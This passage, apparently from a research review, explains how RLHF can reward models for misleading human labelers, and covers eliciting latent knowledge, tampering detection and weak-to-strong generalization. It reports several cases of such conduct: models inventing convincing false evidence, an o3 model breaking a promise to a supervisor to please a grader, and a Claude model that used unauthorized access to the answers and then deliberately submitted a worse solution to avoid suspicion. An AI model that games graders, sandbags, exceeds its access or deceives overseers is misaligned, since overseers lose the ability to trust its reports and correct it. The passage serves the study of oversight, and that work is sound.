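Labelers' trust can be just as unhelpful. In a second example, the agent gets 1 point for installing Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, for 5 more. Normal logging reports only errors, so a success leaves no message. A more detailed log would show the success, but labelers dislike reading it, which subtracts 1 point. With a 50% chance of success, normal logging is best, with a true return of 3. If labelers are 90% sure that no message means success, the agent gets the most approval by skipping NumPy, which looks to them like 5.5 points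 but is worth only 1. If they are only 10% sure, it gets the most approval by using the detailed log, which is worth 2.5. Skipping NumPy overtakes the detailed log when labelers are more than 30% sure. Normal logging never gets the most approval, because skipping NumPy leaves the same log as a successful install without the risk of a visible failure.

These examples have only a few possible events and labelers who calculate perfectly from their beliefs. They show how approval can differ from value, but not how often it does in practice.

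### When feedback still identifies the true reward

Ordinary RLHF fails in these examples partly because it does not account for what labelers could see. Lang and colleagues asked what a developer could infer if the developer knew exactly what the labelers believed.

In the NumPy example, the developer could recover the true reward. Suppose labelers are 90% sure that a silent log means success, and they value a silent log at 5.5. The developer learns from comparisons between attempts with unambiguous logs that skipping NumPy is worth 1. If a quiet success is worth $x$, then $0.1\times1+0.9x=5.5$, so $x=6$. The developer can infer this value from the feedback even though the labelers couldn't tell a quiet success from skipping NumPy.

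In the CUDA example, however, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard error messages. If labelers think the two cases are equally likely, raising the reward for one by 100 points and lowering it for the other by 100 doesn't change their feedback. A developer with a perfect model of the labelers' beliefs might still infer a reward function that strongly favors discarding error messages.

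The general result is that a return function $\tilde G$ fits all the feedback if and only if

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\mathbf\Gamma,$$

where $c$ is a constant. $\mathbf B$ is the table of the labelers' beliefs, and $\ker\mathbf B$ contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under those beliefs for every possible observation. $\operatorname{im}\mathbf\Gamma$ contains the return functions that come from adding up rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of the two sets the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines everything that matters for choosing a policy.

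They tested belief-aware training in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary RLHF chose a bad policy in all four, while belief-aware training found the best policy in three. In one of those three, the ambiguity remained, and they attributed the success to luck.

If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But the bound on the errors in the returns can be very loose when the observations barely distinguish the possibilities that matter, which is when developers would most want to rely on it.

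### Modeling the labeler's beliefs

No person assigns probabilities to every sequence of events that could lie behind a log with thousands of lines. Lang and Forré assume instead that labelers think about features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security vulnerability. Let $\lambda(s)$ list how strongly each feature is present in an attempt, and let $\epsilon(o)$ list how strongly the labeler believes it is present after seeing observation $o$. If $R$ lists how much the labeler values each feature, then

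$$G(s)=\langle\lambda(s),R\rangle,\qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o)=\langle\epsilon(o),R\rangle.$$

The same values $R$ appear in both formulas. A developer who knows $\epsilon$ can therefore work out $R$ from the feedback and apply it to the true features. For example, if a labeler approves of the hovering robot hand because they believe it has grasped the ball, the developer learns that grasping is good and can reward real grasps.

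Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if any change to $R$ that leaves all of the labeler's feedback the same also leaves every true return the same. The feedback then determines the true returns uniquely. The model is complete whenever the labeler's beliefs vary enough that weighted sums of the lists $\epsilon(o)$ can reproduce the true feature list of every possible attempt.

A labeler's beliefs don't all have to be accurate. Suppose a labeler gives 1 point to a valid program and −4 to a valid program in which they notice a vulnerability. Then a vulnerability must lower the score by 5 points. If the labeler also gives 1 point to a program whose vulnerability they missed, a developer who knows they missed it can correct the score to −4. But if the labeler never notices a vulnerability in any program, the developer can't learn from their feedback how bad vulnerabilities are, and could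 even infer a reward that is higher for programs that have them.

Nobody can write down a person's full list of features, so Lang and Forré propose to approximate it with the internal activity of AI models:

1. Give what the labeler saw to a model that stands in for the labeler, and record its internal activity.
2. Fit a weighted sum of that activity to the labeler's feedback.
3. Apply the same weights to the internal activity of a capable model that reads the full record of what happened.

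An approximate belief model works if it covers the true belief model, meaning it can represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the true model can, and is also complete. Coverage would follow if the features people care about were weighted sums of the models' internal activity and the stand-in's activity translated into the labeler's beliefs in the same way. Lang and Forré cite interpretability research that finds many human concepts are represented in roughly this way.

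Lang and Forré suggest using the capable model itself as the stand-in, but showing it only what the labeler saw. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model has no access to hidden events while it learns from the labels, so it can't learn that hidden failures earn approval. The method fails when the model interprets the visible material better than the labeler does. The model might detect a vulnerability that the labeler overlooked and learn from the label that vulnerabilities are fine. For such cases, they suggest asking the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. Either might fail to reproduce real labelers' blind spots. They ran no experiments and describe the proposal as preliminary.

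### Evidence from language models

Labelers can also miss information that is available to them because they lack the time or capacity to review everything an agent did. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) treats this as another case of partial observability.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how people judge model outputs under time limits. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long passage, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check each program. Both groups judged outputs from small models (7 billion parameters) before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. The researchers scored the readers' judgments against answers that other people had agreed on without time limits,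 and the students' judgments against an average of 34 tests per program.

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their outputs more often. The false approval rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval (points) | False approvals before RLHF (%) | False approvals after RLHF (%) |
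|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments made without time limits | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

On the reading questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the students' tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

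The programming result is the least surprising, because the researchers had no large set of human judgments to train on and instead rewarded programs for passing two simple tests that imitated how the students checked programs. The second row is better evidence, because its reward came from the choices of ordinary chatbot users. The first row shows that removing time pressure when collecting the training judgments was not enough to prevent the problem.

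Less careful checking does not explain the results. The readers used the full three minutes with both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. However, the models were far weaker than current ones, and people with more time might have caught many of the errors.

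A model can learn to please labelers without having any concept of a labeler. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also act on beliefs about what earns reward. They studied the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training.

Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If both copies tend to write in the style their documents attribute to the grader, the model is favoring the grader over users. The researchers first tested this method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party correctly.

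They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, how much the model favored each party changed little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests but mixed on the other two.

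In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task.

| Stage of training | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing the task (%) | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. Before training on any documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the table, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It mostly stopped lying when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents also said that the leadership cared more about finishing the task.

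Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the rise, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and concluded that none accounted for it. But the grader was software, so the experiment does not show that the model exploits the limits of human perception. It does suggest that such exploitation could get worse, because a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader could adjust to a new grader's blind spots as soon as it learned about them, without further training.

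Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from other recent models. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." This is a single episode, but it clearly shows a model managing what a reviewer would see. Models don't always write such reasoning down. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

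### Whether intent matters

None of this requires an intent to deceive. The theorem does not address what a policy knows or wants, and the robot hand could hover in front of the ball without any awareness that someone was watching. Lang and colleagues call inflation "deceptive" because it systematically gives labelers false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, though some other definitions also require intention.

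Labelers are misled either way, so the reply does not make the problem smaller. It also means that methods that look for deliberate deception may miss the problem. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. An earlier probe of this kind had scored an AUC of 0.993 at detecting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues' version did little better than guessing on the models they had trained with ordinary RLHF.

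Intent, or something like it, matters for predicting what a model will do next. An agent that has learned a habit of discarding error messages will probably keep doing so in similar tasks, where an overseer can catch it by checking. But a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader may behave well when it expects a check and differently when it doesn't. The o3 results are evidence that the model acted on such beliefs, but they come only from versions without safety training and mostly from coding tasks.

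### How much better feedback could fix

Another reply is that the feedback is at fault, so better-informed labelers, or training that accounts for what labelers believe, could remove much of the problem. This reply is most convincing when the missing information is easy to show. If the log always recorded errors, the agent installing CUDA would gain nothing by trying to hide them, and a second camera would have exposed the hovering hand. Labelers also don't need full information every time. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgments based on everything that happened with many cheaper ones based on part of it.

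It is less convincing when labelers already have the material but lack the time or skill to judge it. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had the whole passage. A longer record could make their task harder, much as the detailed log had a drawback in the NumPy example.

Belief-aware training could in principle help in those cases too, but it has worked only in tiny simulations where the researchers knew the labelers' beliefs exactly. Real labelers differ, and their beliefs change as they learn what a model tends to do. The training also needs labelers to notice each kind of harm at least some of the time. If a harm depends on a cue that no labeler ever perceives, and no labeler suspects the harm for any other reason, their feedback contains no information about how much they would mind it. Labelers could instead ask the model what happened, but that helps only if the model reports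 what it observed rather than what they are likely to believe.

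## Whether a model learns the truth or what its labelers believe

Suppose developers train a model to answer questions about what an agent did, using answers that labelers give after reading the agent's log. The model could learn to report what happened, or to report what a labeler would believe after reading the log. Both strategies fit the labels equally well wherever the labelers judge correctly. They give different answers only where the labelers are wrong, and in those cases reporting what a labeler would believe fits the labels better.

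### Informed oversight

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a related difficulty, the informed oversight problem. An overseer rewards an agent and wants it to do its best by the overseer's standards. Saunders retells Christiano's example in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. The agent must write an original critical essay using the books in a library, but the library is so large that the overseer can compare the essay with only a small fraction of them. An essay copied from a book the overseer did not check looks original and earns the same reward as an honest one.

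A smarter overseer can have the same problem. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) gives the example of an agent that solves a Sudoku puzzle and submits only some of the squares. If the puzzle has many solutions, an overseer who finds a different one can't tell whether the submitted squares belong to a valid solution. Christiano concluded that the overseer must know what the agent knows.

Saunders proposed using large penalties to make up for rare checks. If the overseer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of checking the book that was copied, and undetected copying earns 1 point, then a penalty of more than 999 points makes copying lose points on average. But the penalty might also lead an agent to write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, to reduce the risk of resembling some book by accident. The method cannot work if the only sign of copying is a cue that no overseer can perceive,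 because the chance of detection is then zero and no penalty is large enough.

### The vault and its two reporters

Another approach is to ask the model. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined this idea with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defenses in three steps:

1. A model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
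2. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and another model learns to predict their judgments.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video scores well.

People can judge the video without understanding the actions. But the search may find actions that swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a false picture, and people would approve of the resulting video.

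To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. To extract it, they add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Labelers train the reporter on simple cases where they are confident of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer correctly in cases they can't judge.

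This training could produce either of two reporters. The **direct translator** converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports whether that point is in the room. The **human simulator** uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person would conclude, and reports that. If a convincing fake has replaced the diamond, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

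The table shows how well each would fit labels for 1,000 videos, assuming that the predictor is right about what happened.

| Labels | Labels the direct translator gets wrong | Labels the human simulator gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 0 |
| 100 wrong through random slips | 100 | 100 |
| 100 wrong because the video fooled the labelers | 100 | 0 |

Labelers' random errors don't favor the human simulator, because it can't predict them either. But it can predict the errors labelers make when they are fooled, so those errors make it the better fit. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside and assume that all the labels are correct. Even then, both reporters fit the labels equally well, so the labels don't determine which one training will find.

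### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas through a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a plausible situation in which that method would still produce a human simulator.

One proposal for getting better labels is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits number 9. Observers who think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong. The operator's labels will then match the answers of the direct translator but not those of a reporter that simulates the observers.

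The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter fits the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. But it would miss an attack that relies on something no person understands, such as one that corrupts the camera's memory through an unknown property of transistors.

AI assistants could first teach people more physics, perhaps by methods such as debate. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network to make good predictions may take far fewer resources than discovering the same facts and explaining them in a way people can follow. The network's predictions could then still rely on facts that people don't understand, even if developers spent as much as they could on explanations.

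A different proposal leaves the labels alone and penalizes complicated reporters. The direct translator might be simpler than the human simulator, because it only has to look up the relevant facts, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. The counterexample is a predictor that represents the world very differently from people, for example as atoms or fields instead of objects. Even counting the people in the room could then take a long calculation. Translation gets harder as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, but the human simulator stays the same size because the people it models haven't changed.

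Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalizing computation time, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They could not rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to give the direct translator a lasting advantage. The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change when the world changes but the video doesn't. But a human simulator could earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider consistent with the video.

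These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not that it probably would. ARC rejects a method after finding one plausible way it could fail, because it wants methods that keep working however capable models become. Finding out what today's training tends to produce requires experiments.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob." In addition problems, for example, they trained the models to accept a sum for "Bob" only if its first digit was one too high, so that 25 + 31 = 66 counted as true. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

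They then trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true. They used only questions with Alice's name for training, which the model answered correctly. When they applied the probes to Bob's questions, a probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would be wrong wherever the model was, while one that had learned to detect the truth would still be right.

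Most probes followed the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between the model's untruthful and truthful settings. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The AUC was 0.53 for probes trained on Bob's own answers and 0.87 for probes trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions. The best method reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the lower figure to the higher. More capable models generally gave better results.

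Probes on a network's middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's answer. Results also varied with the kind of question, and the best method recovered only 40% of the gap on a set of science questions.

Mallen and colleagues also tried methods that need almost no labels. One searches for a direction in the model's activity that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. This consistency requirement may be too weak, because Bob's false beliefs about sums are as consistent as the true ones.

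This is good evidence that a model can represent the truth while giving a different answer, and that labels for easy questions can be enough to find that representation. But the experiment is easier than ARC's problem in two ways. The models were trained to answer correctly for Alice, so representing the truth stayed useful. And Bob is wrong on easy questions as well as hard ones, so a probe that tracked his beliefs would have failed on its training questions. Real labelers are usually right about easy questions, so a probe that tracked their beliefs would fit the training labels.

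Later work has mostly studied models with a planted error or secret. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word never appears in the training data or the prompt, but both ordinary questioning and methods that examine the model's internal activity recover it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report on the model's internal states, instead of using a separate probe. *MechELK* (2026) includes quirky models as one of its three benchmarks.

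A method that works on planted errors may not work on errors that arise in ordinary training, as Wen and colleagues found with their probe for flawed programs.

### Detecting tampering without reading out the truth

An overseer might be able to notice that something is wrong without knowing whether the diamond is still there. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. In a trusted set of videos, the predictor predicts an image of a diamond because the diamond stays in place and reflects light. If a robber substitutes a fake, the image may be identical, but the predictor reaches it through different calculations. A detector that recognized this difference could raise an alarm without determining what the robber did.

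The main difficulty is defining a "reason" precisely enough to test for it in a large network, and ARC did not yet have a definition it considered adequate. As a simple substitute, Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes on all of a model's layers for Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs were for new questions. The best versions of this detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of 0.95, although they were fitted without any of Bob's examples.

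The detector could have been reacting to Bob's name instead of the wrong answers. It was less accurate on the question sets where the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests that the change in behavior mattered. But even on those sets it usually did much better than chance, so the name may have contributed too.

Measurement tampering is the more general case, in which several instruments indicate success for the wrong reason. ARC suggested studying it in a small simulated world where a diamond sits on a pressure plate that measures its weight, and two cameras record the color of whatever is in front of them. A robot can protect the diamond from a robber, or push diamond-colored objects in front of the cameras and something of the right weight onto the plate. All three instruments then give the same readings whether or not the diamond is safe, so adding instruments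 helps only if the robot can't fake all their readings.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built tests of this kind for language models in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). As Mallen and colleagues describe the design, Roger's team trained models to predict several imperfect measurements of an outcome. They then trained probes and fine-tuned models to predict the outcome itself, using only examples where the measurements were accurate, and tested whether the predictions stayed reliable where the measurements were inaccurate.

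This setup is closer to ARC's problem than the quirky models are in one respect, because nobody trains the model on the true outcome. The model represents the outcome only as far as that helps it predict the measurements. Mallen and colleagues see this as a weakness, since a failure might mean only that the model never had the information. A quirky model, by contrast, shows that it has the information whenever it answers correctly for Alice.

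Roger and colleagues recommended that later researchers build better benchmarks, or train a policy and measure directly whether it succeeds. A policy trained to produce good measurements would search for ways to tamper with them, as the robot hand in effect did when it hovered in front of the ball. A fixed set of examples includes only the tampering its designers thought of.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

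The most encouraging evidence comes from training a model on a weak supervisor's labels without looking inside the model. In 2023 Burns and colleagues proposed using a small model as a stand-in for human supervisors to study how people might supervise AI more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier. GPT-4 became more accurate than its supervisor, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization.

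They measured it by performance gap recovered (PGR). If the supervisor's accuracy is $a_{\text{weak}}$, the student's accuracy is $a_{\text{student}}$, and the same student trained on correct labels would reach $a_{\text{ceiling}}$, then

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}}-a_{\text{weak}}}.$$

A student that only matches its supervisor has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling, the accuracy it would have if every label were correct, has a PGR of 1. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is two thirds. Mallen and colleagues' figures for their probes are a version of this measure, with AUC instead of accuracy.

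Training pushed the student to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, without any indication of which were wrong. According to Awano and Suzuki (2026) in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues favored the explanation that the student had already learned the relevant concepts from its original training on large amounts of text, and the weak labels only had to indicate which concept the developers wanted. If "true" is one of those concepts, somewhat unreliable labels might be enough to make a model report the truth.

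Awano and Suzuki proved that this can happen in a small neural network. Their student starts with only approximate information about the direction of a useful feature. Training on the weak model's output leads it to the right direction, with fewer examples than the weak model needed, and leaves its other abilities largely intact. The weak model's error still limits how precisely the student can find the feature.

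A student can even learn a cue that its supervisor can't use. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes simplified images, some with an easy cue to the category, some with a hard cue and some with both. In pictures of dogs, the face might be the easy cue and the tail the hard one. The weak supervisor can learn faces, but it does no better than guessing on images that show only a tail.

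When the weak model labels images that show both a face and a tail, it gets most labels right by using the face. A stronger student trained on those labels learns that tails also predict the label, so it can classify images that show only a tail. The student has learned to use U (the tail) from labels based entirely on V (the face), and U makes it more accurate than the labeler. Oh and colleagues proved that with plenty of data, the student's error on new images can fall almost to zero while it still disagrees with some of the labels it trained on.

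This requires images with both cues to be much more common than images with only the hard one. Otherwise the weak model's guesses about tails could outweigh what the student learns from the images with faces. The improvement can also be temporary. When Oh and colleagues kept training until the student fit every label, its error rose nearly to the weak model's level. Burns and colleagues had also needed to stop training early.

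The tails in this example do belong to dogs. If most of the dogs also wore leashes, the student could learn to use leashes as a cue in the same way, and it would wrongly detect a dog when it saw a leash tied to an empty post. Learning an unseen cue from a weak supervisor is the same process as learning a shortcut, and the two differ in whether the cue keeps predicting the truth in new situations.

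### Which errors a student inherits

Training a model on many similar videos works much like taking a majority vote, so random labeling mistakes average out. If each labeler independently makes a mistake on 20% of videos, the majority of 25 labelers will be wrong less than once in 1,000 videos. But if a fake diamond is convincing enough to fool every labeler, the majority will be wrong every time.

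Random errors in a model's training data can become systematic errors in the labels it gives another model. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a teacher that learns a linear formula from noisy data and then labels new examples for a student of the same kind. The random noise left fixed errors in the teacher's formula, and these errors affect every label it produces.

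The student can still do better than the teacher if it gets the right number of labels. With too few, it learns little. With a moderate number, it may pick up the strongest patterns in the teacher's formula, which are mostly correct, and miss many of the fainter ones, which are mostly noise. Once it has as many labels as there are numbers in the formula, it can copy the teacher exactly, including its errors. The best range of label counts depends on the noise and on how the information is spread across the inputs. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) that found a similar pattern in language models, where more labels from the teacher eventually removed the student's advantage.

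In RLHF, the reward model serves as this teacher. Labelers' random mistakes may average out during its training, but any that remain become fixed errors in the scores that train the policy.

In Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, the limit is on the patterns a student can represent instead of the number of labels. They consider students that, like a linear formula, combine a fixed set of patterns, and they measure error by its average square. A supervisor's error $e$ then splits into a part $e_\parallel$ that the student can represent and a part $e_\perp$ that it can't. If $A$ is the error the student would have even with correct labels, then

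$$\text{supervisor's error}=\|e_\parallel\|^2+\|e_\perp\|^2,\qquad \text{student's error}=\|e_\parallel\|^2+A.$$

The student's error includes all of $e_\parallel$ but none of $e_\perp$, so the student is more accurate than the supervisor when $\|e_\perp\|^2$ is greater than $A$. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A supervisor's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how useful its labels are.

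Under the formula, a student that can represent every pattern has $A=0$ and $e_\perp=0$, so with unlimited labels it copies its supervisor exactly. Real language models are not linear, and developers stop training long before that point. But the more easily a model can represent its labelers' mistakes, the less this kind of filtering protects it.

The results of Burns and colleagues may not carry over fully to human supervisors. Their supervisor was a small model, and nothing in particular would have made the student good at predicting its mistakes. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including human misconceptions, so a person's false beliefs may be much easier for them to predict.

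Adding supervisors doesn't necessarily help. Suppose all of them share an error $h$, so that each one's answer differs from the truth $f$ by $h$ plus some error of its own. They would give the same answers in a world where the truth was $f+h$ and they had only their own errors. Comparing their answers shows where they differ, but it can't reveal $h$. This is the human simulator problem again, with the shared error in place of the labelers' common belief.

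Li and Cai give an example in which the missing information reverses the right decision. Two supervisors give the same answers in two possible worlds. In one world, a student trained on the first supervisor has a higher error than that supervisor, 4.25 against 3.25. In the other, the student's error is lower, 8.25 against 11.25. The results differ because the student always discards a part of the supervisor's answer that is correct in the first world and wrong in the second. Developers can't tell which world they are in from any number of unlabeled examples, so they need some correct labels.

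### What favors the truth and what favors belief

A model is more likely to learn to report the truth when labelers' mistakes are hard to predict from the input, when the model already represents the truth in an easily usable form, and when training stops before the model fits every label. It is more likely to learn to report what labelers believe when many of them make the same mistake for the same visible reason, and when the model is good at predicting people.

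Greater capability can help or hurt. Mallen and colleagues' probes recovered more of the truth from more capable models, but a more capable model can also simulate labelers more accurately. Stopping training early is hard to rely on because the model's agreement with the labels keeps improving even after its accuracy has started to fall, so developers who have only those labels can't tell when to stop.

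Choosing the training examples gives developers more control. In the earlier table, 100 videos fooled the labelers, so the direct translator got 100 labels wrong and the human simulator got none wrong. If a trusted operator stages ten more cases of tampering and labels them correctly, the human simulator gets 10 labels wrong, but the direct translator still gets 100 wrong, so the human simulator still fits the labels better. If developers also remove the 100 misleading videos, the direct translator gets none wrong and fits better.

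Labelers can't pick out individual misleading videos, since they don't know when they were fooled. Developers could instead leave out whole classes of situations, for example by using only videos in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. The reporter then has to generalize from easy cases to hard ones. In the quirky models, this lowered the best method's recovery from 89% to 75%, so most of the benefit remained.

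The ten staged cases rule out only a simulator of people whom those cases would have fooled. They can't rule out ARC's simulator of a more thorough person, because someone understands every case that people can stage. If nobody understands a kind of tampering, a reporter that tells the truth and one that simulates a person would both fit all the labels, and developers would have to look for evidence in how the reporter reaches its answers.

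## Finding out which cues a model uses

Pfungst suspected that Clever Hans was watching the questioner, so he put blinders on the horse and counted the correct answers. An overseer who suspects that a model uses a particular cue can similarly remove or change the cue and measure how often the model is still right. Without a suspected cue, the overseer first needs a method for finding candidates. Such methods exist, but those that rely less on prior guesses usually give results that are harder to interpret.

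### Changing a suspected cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately trained models to use shortcuts. In one case, a model estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, and the researchers had pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. To measure how much the model relied on the tag, they took untagged images that it had placed in other categories, added the tag, and counted how many switched:

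$$\text{score}=P(\text{"pre-puberty" with the tag}\mid\text{another answer without it}).$$

If 180 of 200 images switch, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and category they tested.

A high score shows that the cue changes the model's answer, which decoding the cue from the model's internal activity cannot show. But the edit to the input has to alter only the cue. Covering a tag with a black square, for example, also adds a square, and the model may react to that instead. The larger limitation is that researchers can only test cues they have thought of.

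### Heat maps

A heat map colors each part of an image according to how much it affected the model's answer. One simple version calculates how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. The overseer can make a heat map without first guessing which cue the model uses, and heat maps have exposed some shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2016 demonstration that a classifier was recognizing wolves by the snow behind them.

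A heat map shows where the influential pixels are, but not what the model detects there. A bright patch over a lung might mean that the model detected a tumor, or a tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. A cue spread across the whole image, such as a compression trace, has no specific location to highlight.

Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of heat map on models whose shortcuts they knew. The shortcuts were a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They made three comparisons:

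- They compared the shortcut model's heat maps for images containing the shortcut with an ideal map that highlighted only the shortcut. This tests whether heat maps can confirm a known cue.
- They compared the shortcut model with a normal one on images without the shortcut. If the maps look alike, an engineer who has only such images will notice nothing wrong.
- They compared the same two models on images containing the shortcut. If the maps look alike, the normal model will appear to use a shortcut that it ignores.

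The heat maps could confirm a known, visible cue such as the tag, but were less effective for the blur. They did not reliably reveal a shortcut when the engineer did not know what to look for. They also highlighted shortcuts in models that did not rely on them.

Two other kinds of explanation had similar problems. One measures how strongly a model's answer depends on a concept the user supplies, so the user must already have the right one in mind. The other ranks training examples by their influence on an answer. To confirm a suspected tag this way, the user has to start from an image that contains the tag.

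The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned some of the participants about possible shortcuts. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants detect the shortcut. Among those who were warned, only the concept-based method helped, and only when the shortcut was visible.

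*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this result is. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some types may be effective. But a person looking at a single explanation may not notice a difference that a statistical comparison can find between two sets of explanations. An engineer checking a new model also has no shortcut-free copy to compare it with.

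### Two classifiers that behave identically

Suppose two classifiers give the same answer on every labeled example an overseer has, but one uses the intended cue and the other uses a shortcut. The AI researcher Samuel Marks proposed telling them apart as a test for methods that look inside models. In the hard version, the overseer has no examples on which the classifiers disagree. In an easier version, the overseer has such examples but not the correct answers. Telling the direct translator from the human simulator is a case of this problem, because they give the same answers wherever labelers judge correctly.

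Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) solved a simple case of the hard version in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using a method they call SHIFT. They trained a classifier on short professional biographies to tell professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did.

The researchers built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model. To see what it had learned, they tested it on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62%. The researchers used the balanced set only to measure results, because an overseer facing the hard version wouldn't have it.

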